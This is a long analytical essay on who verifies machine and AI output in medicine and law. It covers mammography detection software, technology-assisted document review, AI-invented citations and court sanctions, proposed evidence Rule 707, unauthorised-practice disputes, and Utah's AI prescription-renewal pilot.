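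Pathologists and the laboratories they direct still do the work, but federal officials decide how much each person may do and which machines may help. Some laboratories had put profit ahead of safety, and that changed only after a newspaper and a legislature intervened. Outsiders could also count missed cancers, so Abbott would expect a profession to lose some control over this kind of work.

### Computer-aided detection in mammography

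Computer-aided detection software marked suspicious areas on mammograms. The FDA approved it in 1998. According to *The Current State of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging and Nuclear Medicine*, the agency required radiologists to read the image themselves before they saw the marks. Some researchers now recommend the same precaution for AI advice.

Radiologists were slow to adopt computer-aided detection software for mammograms until Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, raised its payment for using it in 2002. Fewer than 5 per cent of American screening mammograms were read with the software in 2001. By 2008 the share among Medicare patients was 74 per cent. *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service* attributes the rise to the higher payment.

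The first prominent critics were researchers. In 2007 Joshua Fenton and colleagues reported on 43 American facilities, seven of which had introduced the software. At those seven, biopsies rose by about a fifth, while the number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms rose only from 4.15 to 4.20. The National Cancer Institute summarised their estimate that, for each extra cancer diagnosed because of the software, 156 women came back for tests they didn't need and 14 had unnecessary biopsies. The American College of Radiology replied in a May 2007 statement (ACR 2007) that newer versions might do better and that the study could not show how many cancers radiologists would have missed without the software.

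A much larger study then tested the software on newer digital mammograms. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared 495,818 mammograms read with the software and 129,807 read without it, using cancer registries to identify the women who had breast cancer.

| | With software | Without software |
|---|---|---|
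| Share of cancers caught | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |

None of these differences showed a statistically significant benefit from the software. The 107 radiologists who used it only some of the time caught 83.3 per cent of cancers with it and 89.6 per cent without it. Lehman and colleagues urge caution about that comparison because it covers only part of the data. Still, it fits an earlier finding that radiologists were more likely to miss a visible tumour if the software had not marked it.

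The number of false marks probably explains much of this. Lehman and colleagues calculated that, even on the most optimistic view, the software would reveal one extra cancer for every 1,000 women, and radiologists would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks to find it. The software did better when it replaced a second reader. *Detecting and classifying lesions in mammograms with Deep Learning* cites a large British trial in which one reader with the software did about as well as two readers without it. The software could save labour in Britain, which normally paid for two readers, but it gave American radiologists, who mostly worked alone, more to look at.

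In a commentary that MDedge reported, Fenton called on Congress to end Medicare's payments for computer-aided detection (CAD) in mammography. Yet *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* reports that more than 92 per cent of American facilities with digital mammography had a CAD system in 2016.

Radiologists kept control, since they could ignore any mark. A radiologist had read and signed off every one of those mammograms, but in 17 years this had not revealed whether the software worked. A radiologist who dismisses a mark rarely learns whether it was right, and one who finds a tumour with the software's help can't know whether they would have seen it anyway. Researchers needed the cancer registries to find out. They have been quicker to evaluate the AI systems that followed. Besides Sweden's MASAI trial, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for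 cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* already covers 461,818 women in Germany.

### Sorting documents for lawsuits

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. A large company may have millions of emails, and for years the standard method was to have junior or temporary lawyers read them. With technology-assisted review, experienced lawyers label some documents as relevant or not, and software learns from these labels to sort the rest.

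Lawyers overestimated how well older search methods worked. In a 1985 study, David Blair and M. E. Maron asked lawyers to search about 40,000 documents from a case over a train accident. The lawyers believed they had found at least 75 per cent of the relevant documents, but they had found about 20 per cent.

Maura Grossman, a lawyer, and Gordon Cormack, a computer scientist, published the most influential comparison of software-assisted and manual document review in 2011. They used results from a government-run research exercise in which teams had searched the emails of Enron, the bankrupt energy company, for five types of document. The software-assisted teams found 77 per cent of the relevant documents on average, while the manual reviewers found 59 per cent. About 85 per cent of the documents the software-assisted teams selected were relevant, compared with 32 per cent for the manual reviewers.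 People on the software-assisted teams read only about 2 per cent of the documents.

Grossman and Cormack deliberately chose the two teams most likely to beat manual review. Their result therefore shows that skilled people using good software can do better than exhaustive manual review, but it is weaker evidence about an average product in an average law firm.

In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, women who had worked for an advertising company sued it for sex discrimination. The company wanted to use software to review about three million emails, and the women objected that the plan had no standard for deciding whether the software had worked well enough. In February 2012, Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, approved the software's use in what is usually described as the first such ruling. A higher judge let the decision stand.

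The plan relied on sampling. Lawyers would read a random sample of 2,399 emails to start the training, correct the software over several rounds, and finally read another 2,399 of the emails it had rejected. The size comes from a standard formula. To estimate a proportion to within a margin *e* with 95 per cent confidence, whatever the proportion turns out to be, the sample needs about

*n* = 1.96² × 0.25 / *e*²

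documents. With *e* at 2 percentage points, *n* is 2,401, and a small correction for the size of the collection brings it down to 2,399.

The women's worry was reasonable, because even a small error rate among the rejected emails can mean that many relevant ones were missed. Suppose the software rejects 2.9 million emails, and a final sample of them contains 24 relevant ones, or 1 per cent. That suggests that about 29,000 relevant emails were rejected. If the software had correctly picked out 40,000, it would have found only 58 per cent of the relevant emails. The court can use the sample to estimate roughly how many were missed, but it still has to decide how many misses are acceptable. The company also agreed to show the other side the emails used for training, apart from confidential legal advice, so that the opposing lawyers could object to bad labels.

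By 2015 Peck could write that courts would plainly allow the method when the side handing over the documents wanted it. Lawyers lost a great deal of hourly reading work to software companies but still decided what was relevant. Under the federal rules, a lawyer still signs the response and can face penalties if nobody made a reasonable inquiry.

### The five compared

The dates in the last column start with each tool's first important use, or with its approval in the case of the mammography software, and end when the profession or the courts had a settled way to check it. Choosing the end date takes some judgement.

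| Tool | What people checked | Who approved the tool | Who answered for the result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-assisted proof | The text and the programming methods | Nobody | The authors | 29 years (four colours), 16 years (Kepler) |
| X-rays | Every image | Nobody, at first | The doctor who read it | About 40 years |
| Pap smears | Nearly every slide once, and at least a tenth of the negatives twice | The FDA, for automated screening | The laboratory and its pathologist | More than 40 years |
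| Computer-aided detection | Every mammogram | The FDA | The radiologist | 17 years, to the largest study |
| Technology-assisted review | Samples | Judges, case by case | The lawyer who signed | About 4 years after the 2011 comparison |

Doctors examined every result only with X-rays and mammograms, where reading the images was already their job. With smears, they left most of the examination to technicians and, later, partly to machines. Mathematicians and lawyers stopped trying to read everything once there was too much to read. In all five cases, an identifiable person or laboratory had to answer for the result. Professions reached this arrangement most easily because it took few resources and didn't require anyone to understand the machine.

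The table includes no state licensing boards. The important decisions came from journal editors, a specialty board, Congress, the FDA, Medicare and a federal judge. This counts against the premise that credentialing bodies will check AI results, since they did not do so for any of these tools.

These cases give some support to both accounts of professional control. Doctors put radiographers under their direction, much as Abbott's theory predicts. American radiologists accepted detection software that left them in charge and earned them extra money, years before anyone knew whether it helped patients. The smear rules fit the public-protection account better, although the protection came from outside the profession. Abbott's point about measurement may be the most useful for AI. Outsiders gained influence over smear tests and document review because they could count missed cancers and missed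 emails.

### Tools that do the whole job

One objection is that each of these tools did one task while a professional directed the rest. The software marked a spot, and the radiologist decided what it was. Current AI systems can interview a patient, reach a diagnosis and write the treatment plan, or prove a theorem from a single prompt, and the person using them may know nothing about the subject. Saunders quotes Terence Tao as saying in September that people with "no domain expertise in the area" were solving mathematical problems correctly. If the old safeguards worked because an expert was in charge, they may fail when people use these systems without one.

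Experts did not always direct the earlier tools closely. Appel and Haken said that their program had worked out strategies "far more clever" than those they would have tried. AutoPap filed slides that no person looked at, and no lawyer read most of the three million emails in *Da Silva Moore*. The best checks also didn't require anyone to follow the machine's reasoning. Coq tests a proof regardless of who wrote it, and a cancer registry records the tumours that a screening programme missed, regardless of how the programme works. A hospital could apply the same sort of check to an AI system that handles whole consultations.

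But those checks worked because each covered a narrow question with a definite answer, such as whether an email was relevant or whether a woman had cancer. A whole job contains many such questions. If an AI system gets each step of a ten-step job right 99 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, it completes the whole job without error only about 90 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰). So approving a tool for each step separately doesn't show that it is safe for the whole job. Some mistakes also aren't in any single step, as when every sentence of a lawyer's letter is accurate but the letter pursues the wrong claim.

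The objection is strongest on responsibility. Someone with a licence or a reputation chose to use each of the five tools and could be blamed for it. When a patient or a tenant goes straight to an AI system, no professional is responsible for the answer. The system is then a competitor, like the optometrists whom eye doctors fought in the legislatures. Abbott's theory suggests that lawyers and doctors will resist it much harder than they resisted software they used themselves. *How Professionals Adapt to Artificial Intelligence* (Faulconbridge, 2023) found that AI was creating new kinds of professional work in law and accounting rather than ending the professions. But it studied professionals who still controlled the service, so it can't settle what happens when clients bypass them.

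The older tools also changed slowly enough for people to study them. Researchers needed 17 years to reach a firm conclusion about mammography software, whereas AI companies now replace their leading models within months. Sampling adapts to that pace better than the other checks in these histories. A law firm can draw a new sample of 2,399 emails for every case and every new version of its software, and lawyers can read the sample within days.

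## Who checks AI-produced legal work

Reviewers can check a sample of three million emails because a few mistakes there do little harm. But a single invented case can ruin a brief, so somebody has to check all of it. Premise 4 is that this work will fall to credentialing bodies, which for American lawyers are state bars and state supreme courts.

Suppose a builder sues a customer over an unpaid invoice, and the builder's lawyer has an AI system draft a brief. One of the cases the brief cites doesn't exist. Another is real but held the opposite of what the brief claims. The main argument is a clever theory, not yet considered by any court, about when the time limit for suing began.

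### The lawyer who signs

In federal court, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure makes the lawyer who signs a brief responsible for it. By signing, the lawyer certifies that, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", the arguments are supported by existing law or by a serious argument for changing it. A lawyer may therefore argue a new legal theory but may not rely on an invented case.

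The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies lawyers' ordinary ethical duties to generative AI (GAI). Lawyers must understand a tool's limits, protect their clients' confidences and verify the output. How much checking is enough "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task", as quoted in a guide for law firms by Vaquill, a legal data company. The opinion gives the example of a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts. If the lawyer has tested the tool on some of the contracts and found the summaries accurate, it may not be necessary to read the rest.

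ABA opinions are not binding. The Texas ethics committee published similar advice in February 2025, and in December 2025 the New York City Bar issued guidance on AI tools that record and summarise conversations with clients. All this guidance tells lawyers how to behave, but the bar groups don't review individual briefs.

A firm can take the guidance seriously and still file false statements. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, which the Delaware Court of Chancery decided on 13 November 2026. The lawyer at fault chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. His filing attributed invented quotations to real cases. When he learned of this, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases in place. Brinsa reports that the court ordered him to pay $2,500 himself and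 did not penalize the firm.

Paying for a specialist tool doesn't remove the duty either. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal publisher Thomson Reuters. The appeals court warned that even tools from trusted companies can still make errors.

### The other side and the judge

A customer in a legal dispute with a builder has a strong motive to find mistakes in the builder's AI-produced filing. The customer's lawyer can discover within minutes that a cited case doesn't exist, but has to read a real case to see how it was misdescribed. The lawyer will also attack any new legal theory, which ethics opinions don't help anyone assess. The judge's decision on whether the theory is right is the only expert review it gets.

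Judges and their clerks also catch errors. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware federal case in which the court itself discovered false citations in a brief. The court imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of the three lawyers responsible. It did not fine the third, who had seen the brief only at the last minute but accepted responsibility for it.

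Some courts have tried to make lawyers check AI-produced work by requiring them to certify that they did. Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, issued the first well-known order of this kind in May 2023. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, considered a similar rule for all its cases and decided against it. At least one state has since changed its court rules to require filers to verify that their authorities exist and that the citations are accurate, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

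A certificate may not add much. Careful lawyers already comply with Rule 11, so it would matter mainly for careless ones, who may sign it without reading it. It might help people without lawyers, many of whom have never heard of Rule 11. A rule about whether the cited authorities exist also seems better than one about disclosing AI use, because a judge can look up the cases. Nearly every filing will soon disclose AI use, so the disclosure won't be useful to the judge.

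### Sanctions, and then the bar

If the judge finds the invented case, the penalty will depend partly on what the builder's lawyer does next. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit ordered a lawyer in *Fletcher v. Experian* to pay $2,500 and wrote that a more forthcoming lawyer would probably have received a lighter penalty. In June, the Ninth Circuit fined two lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche* $2,500 each, suspended them from appearing before it for six months and made their firm certify its filings for two years. The largest American sum that Vaquill found was $110,204, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. Lawyers in that case deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law that depended on them, which the judge called a coverup.

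Courts can also remove a lawyer. A federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from an insurance case over three filings with fictitious citations, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. In November 2026 the European Court of Human Rights banned a Romanian lawyer over a submission full of inaccuracies, according to So's *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use* (2026).

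The leading English decision is *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, from June 2025. The High Court heard two cases together. In the first, a housing claim, a barrister had cited five cases that did not exist. In the second, a claim worth about £89 million, a solicitor had relied on research that his client had done with AI, and 18 of the 45 citations were to cases that did not exist. Dame Victoria Sharp and Mr Justice Johnson listed what a court can do about such filings, from a public rebuke and a costs order up to contempt proceedings or, in the worst cases, a referral to the police. They added that guidance alone was not enough and that heads of chambers and managing partners had to take practical steps. They referred both lawyers to their regulators.

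Even after the warning, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 involving undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In one, a barrister in a $21 million oil dispute relied on a ruling that AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge. In another, a police officer used Microsoft's Copilot to write the statement of a victim's mother and told it to aim for the highest sentence, which a citation check would not have revealed.

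The regulator is the last to check a lawyer's work. In November 2023, a Colorado disciplinary judge suspended Zachariah Crabill for a year and a day, with 90 days to be served. Crabill had found the fake cases before a hearing, failed to tell the court and falsely blamed an intern. The discipline concerned his honesty and competence, and nobody had to decide whether his client's motion was right. The bar could likewise discipline the builder's lawyer over the invented case and would have no reason to rule on the deadline theory.

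Even this late involvement is uncommon. Vaquill looked at 587 American entries involving lawyers in the best-known database of such cases and found that 116, about a fifth, were marked as having led to a professional sanction.

### What the count of invented citations shows

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started that database in April 2025. It held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, mainly includes decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. A false citation therefore usually gets in only if somebody noticed it and a judge wrote about it.

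The number of new cases has been falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. He attributes the decline mostly to better AI models. Late entries may reduce the drop. The database grew by about 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, more than the fourth quarter's 117, so some of the added cases were from earlier quarters. But the rate fell from about four cases a day in the third quarter to just over two in the fourth, a large enough drop that at least part of it is probably real.

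The database can't show how often AI-drafted filings contain invented cases, because nobody knows how many filings are drafted with AI. If twice as many people used AI and each filing was half as likely to contain a fake, the count would stay the same. The database also omits any errors that opponents and judges don't catch. As models stop inventing cases, more of the remaining errors may look like those in *Leiske*, where the case is real and someone has to read it to find the error. Charlotin told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered.

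In October, 885 of the 1,492 American entries involved people representing themselves. Entries involving lawyers also rose, from 14 for 2024 to 207 for 2025, and reached 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. National trackers use their own definitions, so their totals differ. For example, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee, 2026) includes suspected as well as confirmed cases.

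### Proposed Rule 707

American judges have come closest to organising expert-level review of AI results when those results are offered as evidence rather than used in legal argument. The law firm Proskauer repeats an example from the committee that drafted the proposal for such review, in which a patient suing a doctor offers an AI diagnostic report that concludes the doctor missed a diagnosis.

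If a radiologist gave that opinion in court, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence would apply. The patient's lawyer would have to persuade the judge that four things were more likely than not:

- the opinion would help the jury;
- it was based on sufficient facts or data;
- it came from reliable principles and methods;
- the expert had applied those methods reliably to this case.

This is often called the *Daubert* standard, after a 1993 Supreme Court decision. The Court suggested that judges ask whether anyone had tested the method, whether it had passed peer review, how often it was wrong, and whether specialists generally accepted it.

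If the radiologist had relied on an AI system, the judge would examine the system too. But the lawyer might instead call a technician who ran the scan through the software and knows nothing about how it works. Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that Rule 702 does not clearly cover this situation. Jesse Furman, a federal judge, chairs the committee, which drafts changes to the evidence rules for federal courts. The committee wrote Rule 707 to stop anyone from avoiding the reliability test by presenting AI output without an expert witness.

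| | Draft published in August 2025 | Draft revised in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | "Machine-generated" evidence | Evidence produced by artificial intelligence |
| When it applies | No expert testifies, and Rule 702 would apply if a witness gave the same conclusion | The same |
| Test | Rule 702's four requirements | The same four, written out |
| Expert to explain the system | Not mentioned | Ordinarily needed, but other proof may do in exceptional circumstances |
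| Warning to the other side | Not mentioned | Reasonable notice |
| Exemption | Simple scientific instruments | Facts that a court can accept without proof |

The committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish the first draft, with the Justice Department opposed. The draft drew more than 70 written comments as well as testimony in January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

Many critics thought the rule unnecessary. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the ABA called it redundant because the existing rules on experts already deal with complicated computer analysis. One witness searched the case law and found no attempt to offer generative AI's conclusions without an expert (U.S. Courts hearing packet, 2026). The legal news site Above the Law noted that plaintiffs' lawyers and in-house company lawyers, who seldom agree, both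 objected at the January hearing.

Other groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, told the committee that the problem already exists, especially in criminal cases. Both sides could be right about what they had seen, because a search of published decisions finds only evidence that somebody challenged, and a defence lawyer who doesn't know how face recognition works may not challenge it. According to its summary of its letter, the American College of Trial Lawyers supported the rule on the ground that AI output often serves the same purpose as expert testimony.

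Another objection, made in Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026), was that the rule's wording would backfire by encouraging lawyers to offer unreliable evidence. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Roth's point is a good answer to the claim that Rule 707 would newly allow such evidence, but it doesn't rule out that more lawyers would offer it once a rule described it.

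Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation pointed out that the term, taken literally, covers a computer printout. *Proposed Rule of Evidence 707*, a 2026 commentary in a Minnesota law journal, put flaws in training data first among the concerns it raised.

The revised draft meets several of these objections. In the accompanying notes, the committee advises judges to ask whether the training data represent the people in the case, whether anyone independent has evaluated the system and whether the other side can get access to it. If nobody can explain how the system reached its conclusion, the judge should usually exclude that conclusion, but an expert could overcome this by describing the training and presenting studies that show a low error rate. A jury might then hear a conclusion that no human can follow, much as mathematicians accept a proof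 they haven't read because Lean has checked it. Validation studies are far weaker evidence than a Lean check, since they show only how the system did on other cases.

Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt University proposes a different rule, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). Witnesses generally can't repeat what another person told them outside court, because that is hearsay, and Bellin would treat AI output the same way. A police officer couldn't simply testify that ChatGPT had identified the culprit, but the exceptions to the hearsay rule would let reliable output in. The committee had doubted that hearsay rules fit, because their remedy is to cross-examine the speaker and nobody can cross-examine an AI system. Bellin's approach would be familiar to judges, but the exceptions were developed for human speakers, so courts would have to work out which of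 them are good signs that software is reliable.

Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. On 7 May 2026 the committee decided to consult technical experts before advancing it or publishing the new draft for comment. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes an October symposium on whether the rule is needed. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are now "inching toward mothballing" the project.

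Even if the rule took effect, it would not apply to the builder's brief, because a brief is argument, not evidence. A judge would do the review with help from experts hired by the parties, and state bars would have no role in it.

### AI that serves clients directly

Every check described so far depends on a lawsuit, and most also depend on a lawyer. Credentialing bodies have a larger role when an AI system advises the public directly, because American states forbid the unauthorised practice of law. Definitions vary, but they usually cover applying the law to a particular person's problem. A company can sell a blank will form, but it may break the law if it tells a customer which form to use and what to write in it.

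In 1999 a Texas committee that enforces these laws persuaded a federal judge to ban Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that helped people draw up wills and leases. Within months the state legislature exempted such software if it carried a clear warning that it was no substitute for a lawyer, and an appeals court threw out the ban.

A law firm sued DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", for unauthorised practice, but a federal judge in Illinois dismissed the case in 2023 because the firm couldn't show that the company had harmed it. A consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), then asked for evidence of quality, which no bar had done. The FTC accused DoNotPay of misleading its customers, since it had never tested whether its service performed as well as a lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000, and the FTC made the order final in 2025.

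In March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in Chicago, alleging among other things that ChatGPT had practised law without a licence. According to the complaint, a woman who had settled a disability claim used ChatGPT to try to reopen it, and Nippon had to pay lawyers to answer a stream of baseless filings. Unusually, the plaintiff is the user's opponent. Unauthorised-practice laws exist mainly to protect clients, so a court might not let an opponent recover money under them. The suit does, however, target the company that made the tool. An opinion piece in CBA National, the magazine of the Canadian Bar Association, complained that every official response in Canada had targeted users, while courts there had flagged at least 249 fictitious citations in a little over two years.

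In August 2020, Utah's Supreme Court opened a regulatory sandbox, in which approved companies can offer legal services that the usual rules would forbid, including services from software with no lawyer involved. In return, the companies report data to an office that checks whether customers were harmed by getting a poor legal result, failing to use their rights because of bad advice, or buying a service they didn't need. Companies offering riskier services report more often. The court has since tightened the entry requirements, and the pilot is due to end in 2027.

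The sandbox checks outcomes across many customers, so it works well for large volumes of work. But it relies on customers noticing harm, and someone who loses after their software overlooked a good defence probably won't realise the software missed it.

English law is more permissive by default. The Legal Services Act 2007 reserves only six kinds of work for authorised people, including conducting litigation and appearing in court. General legal advice and will-writing are not on the list. The Legal Services Board, which oversees the profession's regulators, proposed adding will-writing, but the government rejected the proposal in 2013. An AI company can therefore sell wills in England without a legal regulator's permission.

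In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) announced that it had authorised Garfield.Law, the first law firm in England and Wales to provide its services through AI. The firm needed permission because it handles court claims. It helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000, from the first reminder letter to the small claims hearing. Before authorising it, the SRA asked how the firm would check the quality of its work, protect confidential information, avoid conflicts of interest and deal with invented content. The system must get the client's approval before each step, and it may not propose case law, because the SRA considers it too likely to invent cases. Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system does, and the firm must carry insurance.

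The ban on case law prevents the error that fills Charlotin's database. It matters little in a dispute over an unpaid invoice, which usually depends on whether the supplier delivered the goods, but it would severely limit a service that handled appeals. Philip Young, the former litigator who co-founded the firm, planned to check every output at first and only a sample later. The SRA thus approved the firm and its procedures, as a licensing body normally does, and left the firm to review each letter.

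### Work that no opponent reads

One could argue that law needs no new reviewers because adversarial procedure already supplies them. The other side has a stronger motive to find errors than any paid checker, and the judge has to understand the argument before ruling on it. Mathematicians had to look for volunteers to read AI proofs, but the opposing client already pays a lawyer to look for flaws in every contested brief.

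This argument is strong for contested litigation between parties with lawyers, but much weaker elsewhere, even in other court cases. The Pew Charitable Trusts reported in 2020 that, in US jurisdictions with available data, more than 70 per cent of debt collection lawsuits ended in a default judgment, usually because the defendant never responded. If an AI system sends out thousands of debt claims, many will go uncontested.

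Opposing lawyers also reveal only the errors whose correction helps their own client. The customer's lawyer will point out an invented case in the builder's brief, but won't mention a winning argument that the brief left out. Similarly, if the AI system drafts a contract clause that lets the other company leave the deal without paying, that company's lawyer may well notice and will advise signing.

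The problem is worst with wills. Suppose an AI system drafts a flawless will for a man in England, leaving his house to his daughter, and she signs it as a witness. Under the Wills Act 1837 she loses the gift. Nobody has a reason to look at the will until he dies, perhaps 20 years later, when he can no longer sign a new one. A solicitor would probably have told the family to find a different witness, and so would a good AI system. But if a bad system failed to do so, no opponent or judge would have caught the mistake while the father was alive.

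The reply is right about most legal work, which never reaches a judge, but that doesn't mean a credentialing body must read the wills. Bars have never read the wills that human lawyers write. They rely on training, the threat of discipline and the client's right to sue, and the last two work only if there is a firm to discipline or sue.

### Access to justice and the protection of clients

Strict rules requiring lawyers to check AI-produced legal work protect people who can afford a lawyer. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help, or not enough, with 92 per cent of their substantial civil legal problems. Without an AI system, most of these people would get no legal advice.

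An AI system doesn't have to be as good as a lawyer to help people who would otherwise have no lawyer. Suppose 100 tenants each have a sound defence to eviction. Without AI, ten find a lawyer, and the other 90 don't respond and lose. Now suppose an AI system writes to the court for those 90. If it gets 60 letters right and half of those tenants win, 30 more people keep their homes. The 30 tenants with bad letters are no worse off, because they would have lost anyway. Although an error rate of one in three would end a lawyer's career, the tool still does a lot of good here.

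Defenders of licensing would dispute that a bad letter does no harm. A tenant who would have negotiated time to move out might instead fight a hopeless case and owe the landlord's costs. Some people who could have found a lawyer may also stop looking once a chatbot gives them a confident answer. They also lose the confidentiality that normally protects conversations with a lawyer. In February 2026 Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled that a defendant's exchanges with Anthropic's Claude were not privileged, so prosecutors could use them.

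This reply has some support in Charlotin's database, where a large share of the people represented themselves and relied on tools they couldn't check. But most of them would probably have been in court without a lawyer anyway, and the database leaves out everyone AI helped. Charlotin told Ochsner, in *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, that AI had still improved access to justice.

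Courts have disagreed about the access argument. Upsolve, a non-profit, wanted to train volunteers who aren't lawyers to help New Yorkers answer debt claims, and argued that stopping them would violate free speech. A federal judge agreed in 2022. In September 2025 an appeals court set that ruling aside and told the judge to apply a test that is easier for the state to pass. If free advice from a trained volunteer can count as unauthorised practice, courts have no obvious reason to treat advice from a chatbot more leniently.

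The case for requiring a licence depends on the task. A tenant who would otherwise say nothing in court has little to lose from imperfect help, and the judge will see the result. The case is stronger for wills, because a bad will can do a lot of harm to a couple who could have afforded a solicitor, and nobody will see it for years. Present rules don't follow this pattern. England lets anyone sell wills, while many American states would treat a service that advised the tenant as unauthorised practice of law. Requiring a lawyer to sign off each AI answer would protect the couple at modest cost, but most such tenants would get no answer because they couldn't afford the lawyer.

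## Who checks AI-produced medical decisions

Unlike law, medicine has a regulator, the FDA, that approves some software before sale. Medicine also offers a more direct test of premise 4 in Utah, where an AI system renews prescriptions and the state's Medical Licensing Board asked officials in April 2026 to suspend it.

Suppose a system like Utah's renews a woman's prescription for apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots. Her kidneys have got worse since her doctor chose the dose. The drug is now building up in her blood, so a fall could cause dangerous bleeding.

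### What each authority reviews

The FDA would have looked at the system as a whole, if it looked at all. Software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. But a 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts decision-support software that meets four conditions:

- it doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as scans or heart tracings;
- it displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline;
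- it gives its recommendations to a health professional;
- the professional can check the basis for each recommendation and need not rely mainly on the software.

Under the fourth condition, expert review can replace FDA approval if a doctor is able to check each recommendation, whether or not the doctor does so. Many doctors will probably check poorly because of automation bias.

In January 2026 the FDA published guidance that relaxed its 2022 interpretation of the exemption from device rules. The agency used to treat software as a device if it gave one recommendation instead of a list of options. It now says it won't enforce the device rules against such software when only one option makes clinical sense and the software meets the exemption's other conditions. Software that advises patients directly is still not exempt.

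The guidance sets no separate test for generative AI. Review depends on the purpose for which a company offers its product, so a general chatbot can go unreviewed even though millions of people ask it about their pills. In an October statement, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of American doctors, called for the FDA to oversee generative AI in proportion to its risk.

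A state medical board could discipline a doctor who had approved the woman's renewal carelessly. Some states also regulate how doctors use AI. Since September 2025, Texas has required practitioners to personally review all AI-generated recommendations before making a clinical decision (LexBlog, 2026), and the board can punish a doctor who ignores this rule.

Hospitals choose which tools their staff may use and watch how they perform. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, issued guidance on responsible AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2026* (2026) reports that the commission is also planning a voluntary certification open to more than 22,000 accredited organisations. A hospital could notice that its software was renewing apixaban for too many people with failing kidneys, but a patient who uses an app at home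 has no hospital monitoring it.

Courts and insurers mostly act after the event. If the woman bleeds, she can sue, and a court will decide whether someone failed to take reasonable care. None of these authorities reads her prescription renewal before she takes the tablet, although a pharmacist might.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it waive rules temporarily for companies that want to test AI. One of those companies is Doctronic, which runs a medical chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms of Doctronic's pilot. Despite the word "draft" in the title, the parties signed the agreement in October 2025. The state announced the pilot's launch on 6 January 2026.

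A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The system looks up the patient's prescriptions in Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records, in case a doctor has since changed the dose. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and recent laboratory tests. If it finds no problem, it sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor licensed in Utah. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. Each refill costs $4 and the system may renew 191 drugs, according to MedBound Times' *Utah Becomes First State to Launch AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*.

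Doctronic's application cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its system and a doctor gave the same leading diagnosis 81 per cent of the time and compatible treatment plans 99.2 per cent of the time. The company's chief executive and a co-founder co-wrote the study. It is also weak evidence about renewals, because urgent care usually involves a new complaint, whereas a renewal can go wrong through a slow change the patient hasn't noticed.

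The agreement reduces doctors' review in three stages.

| Stage | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month |

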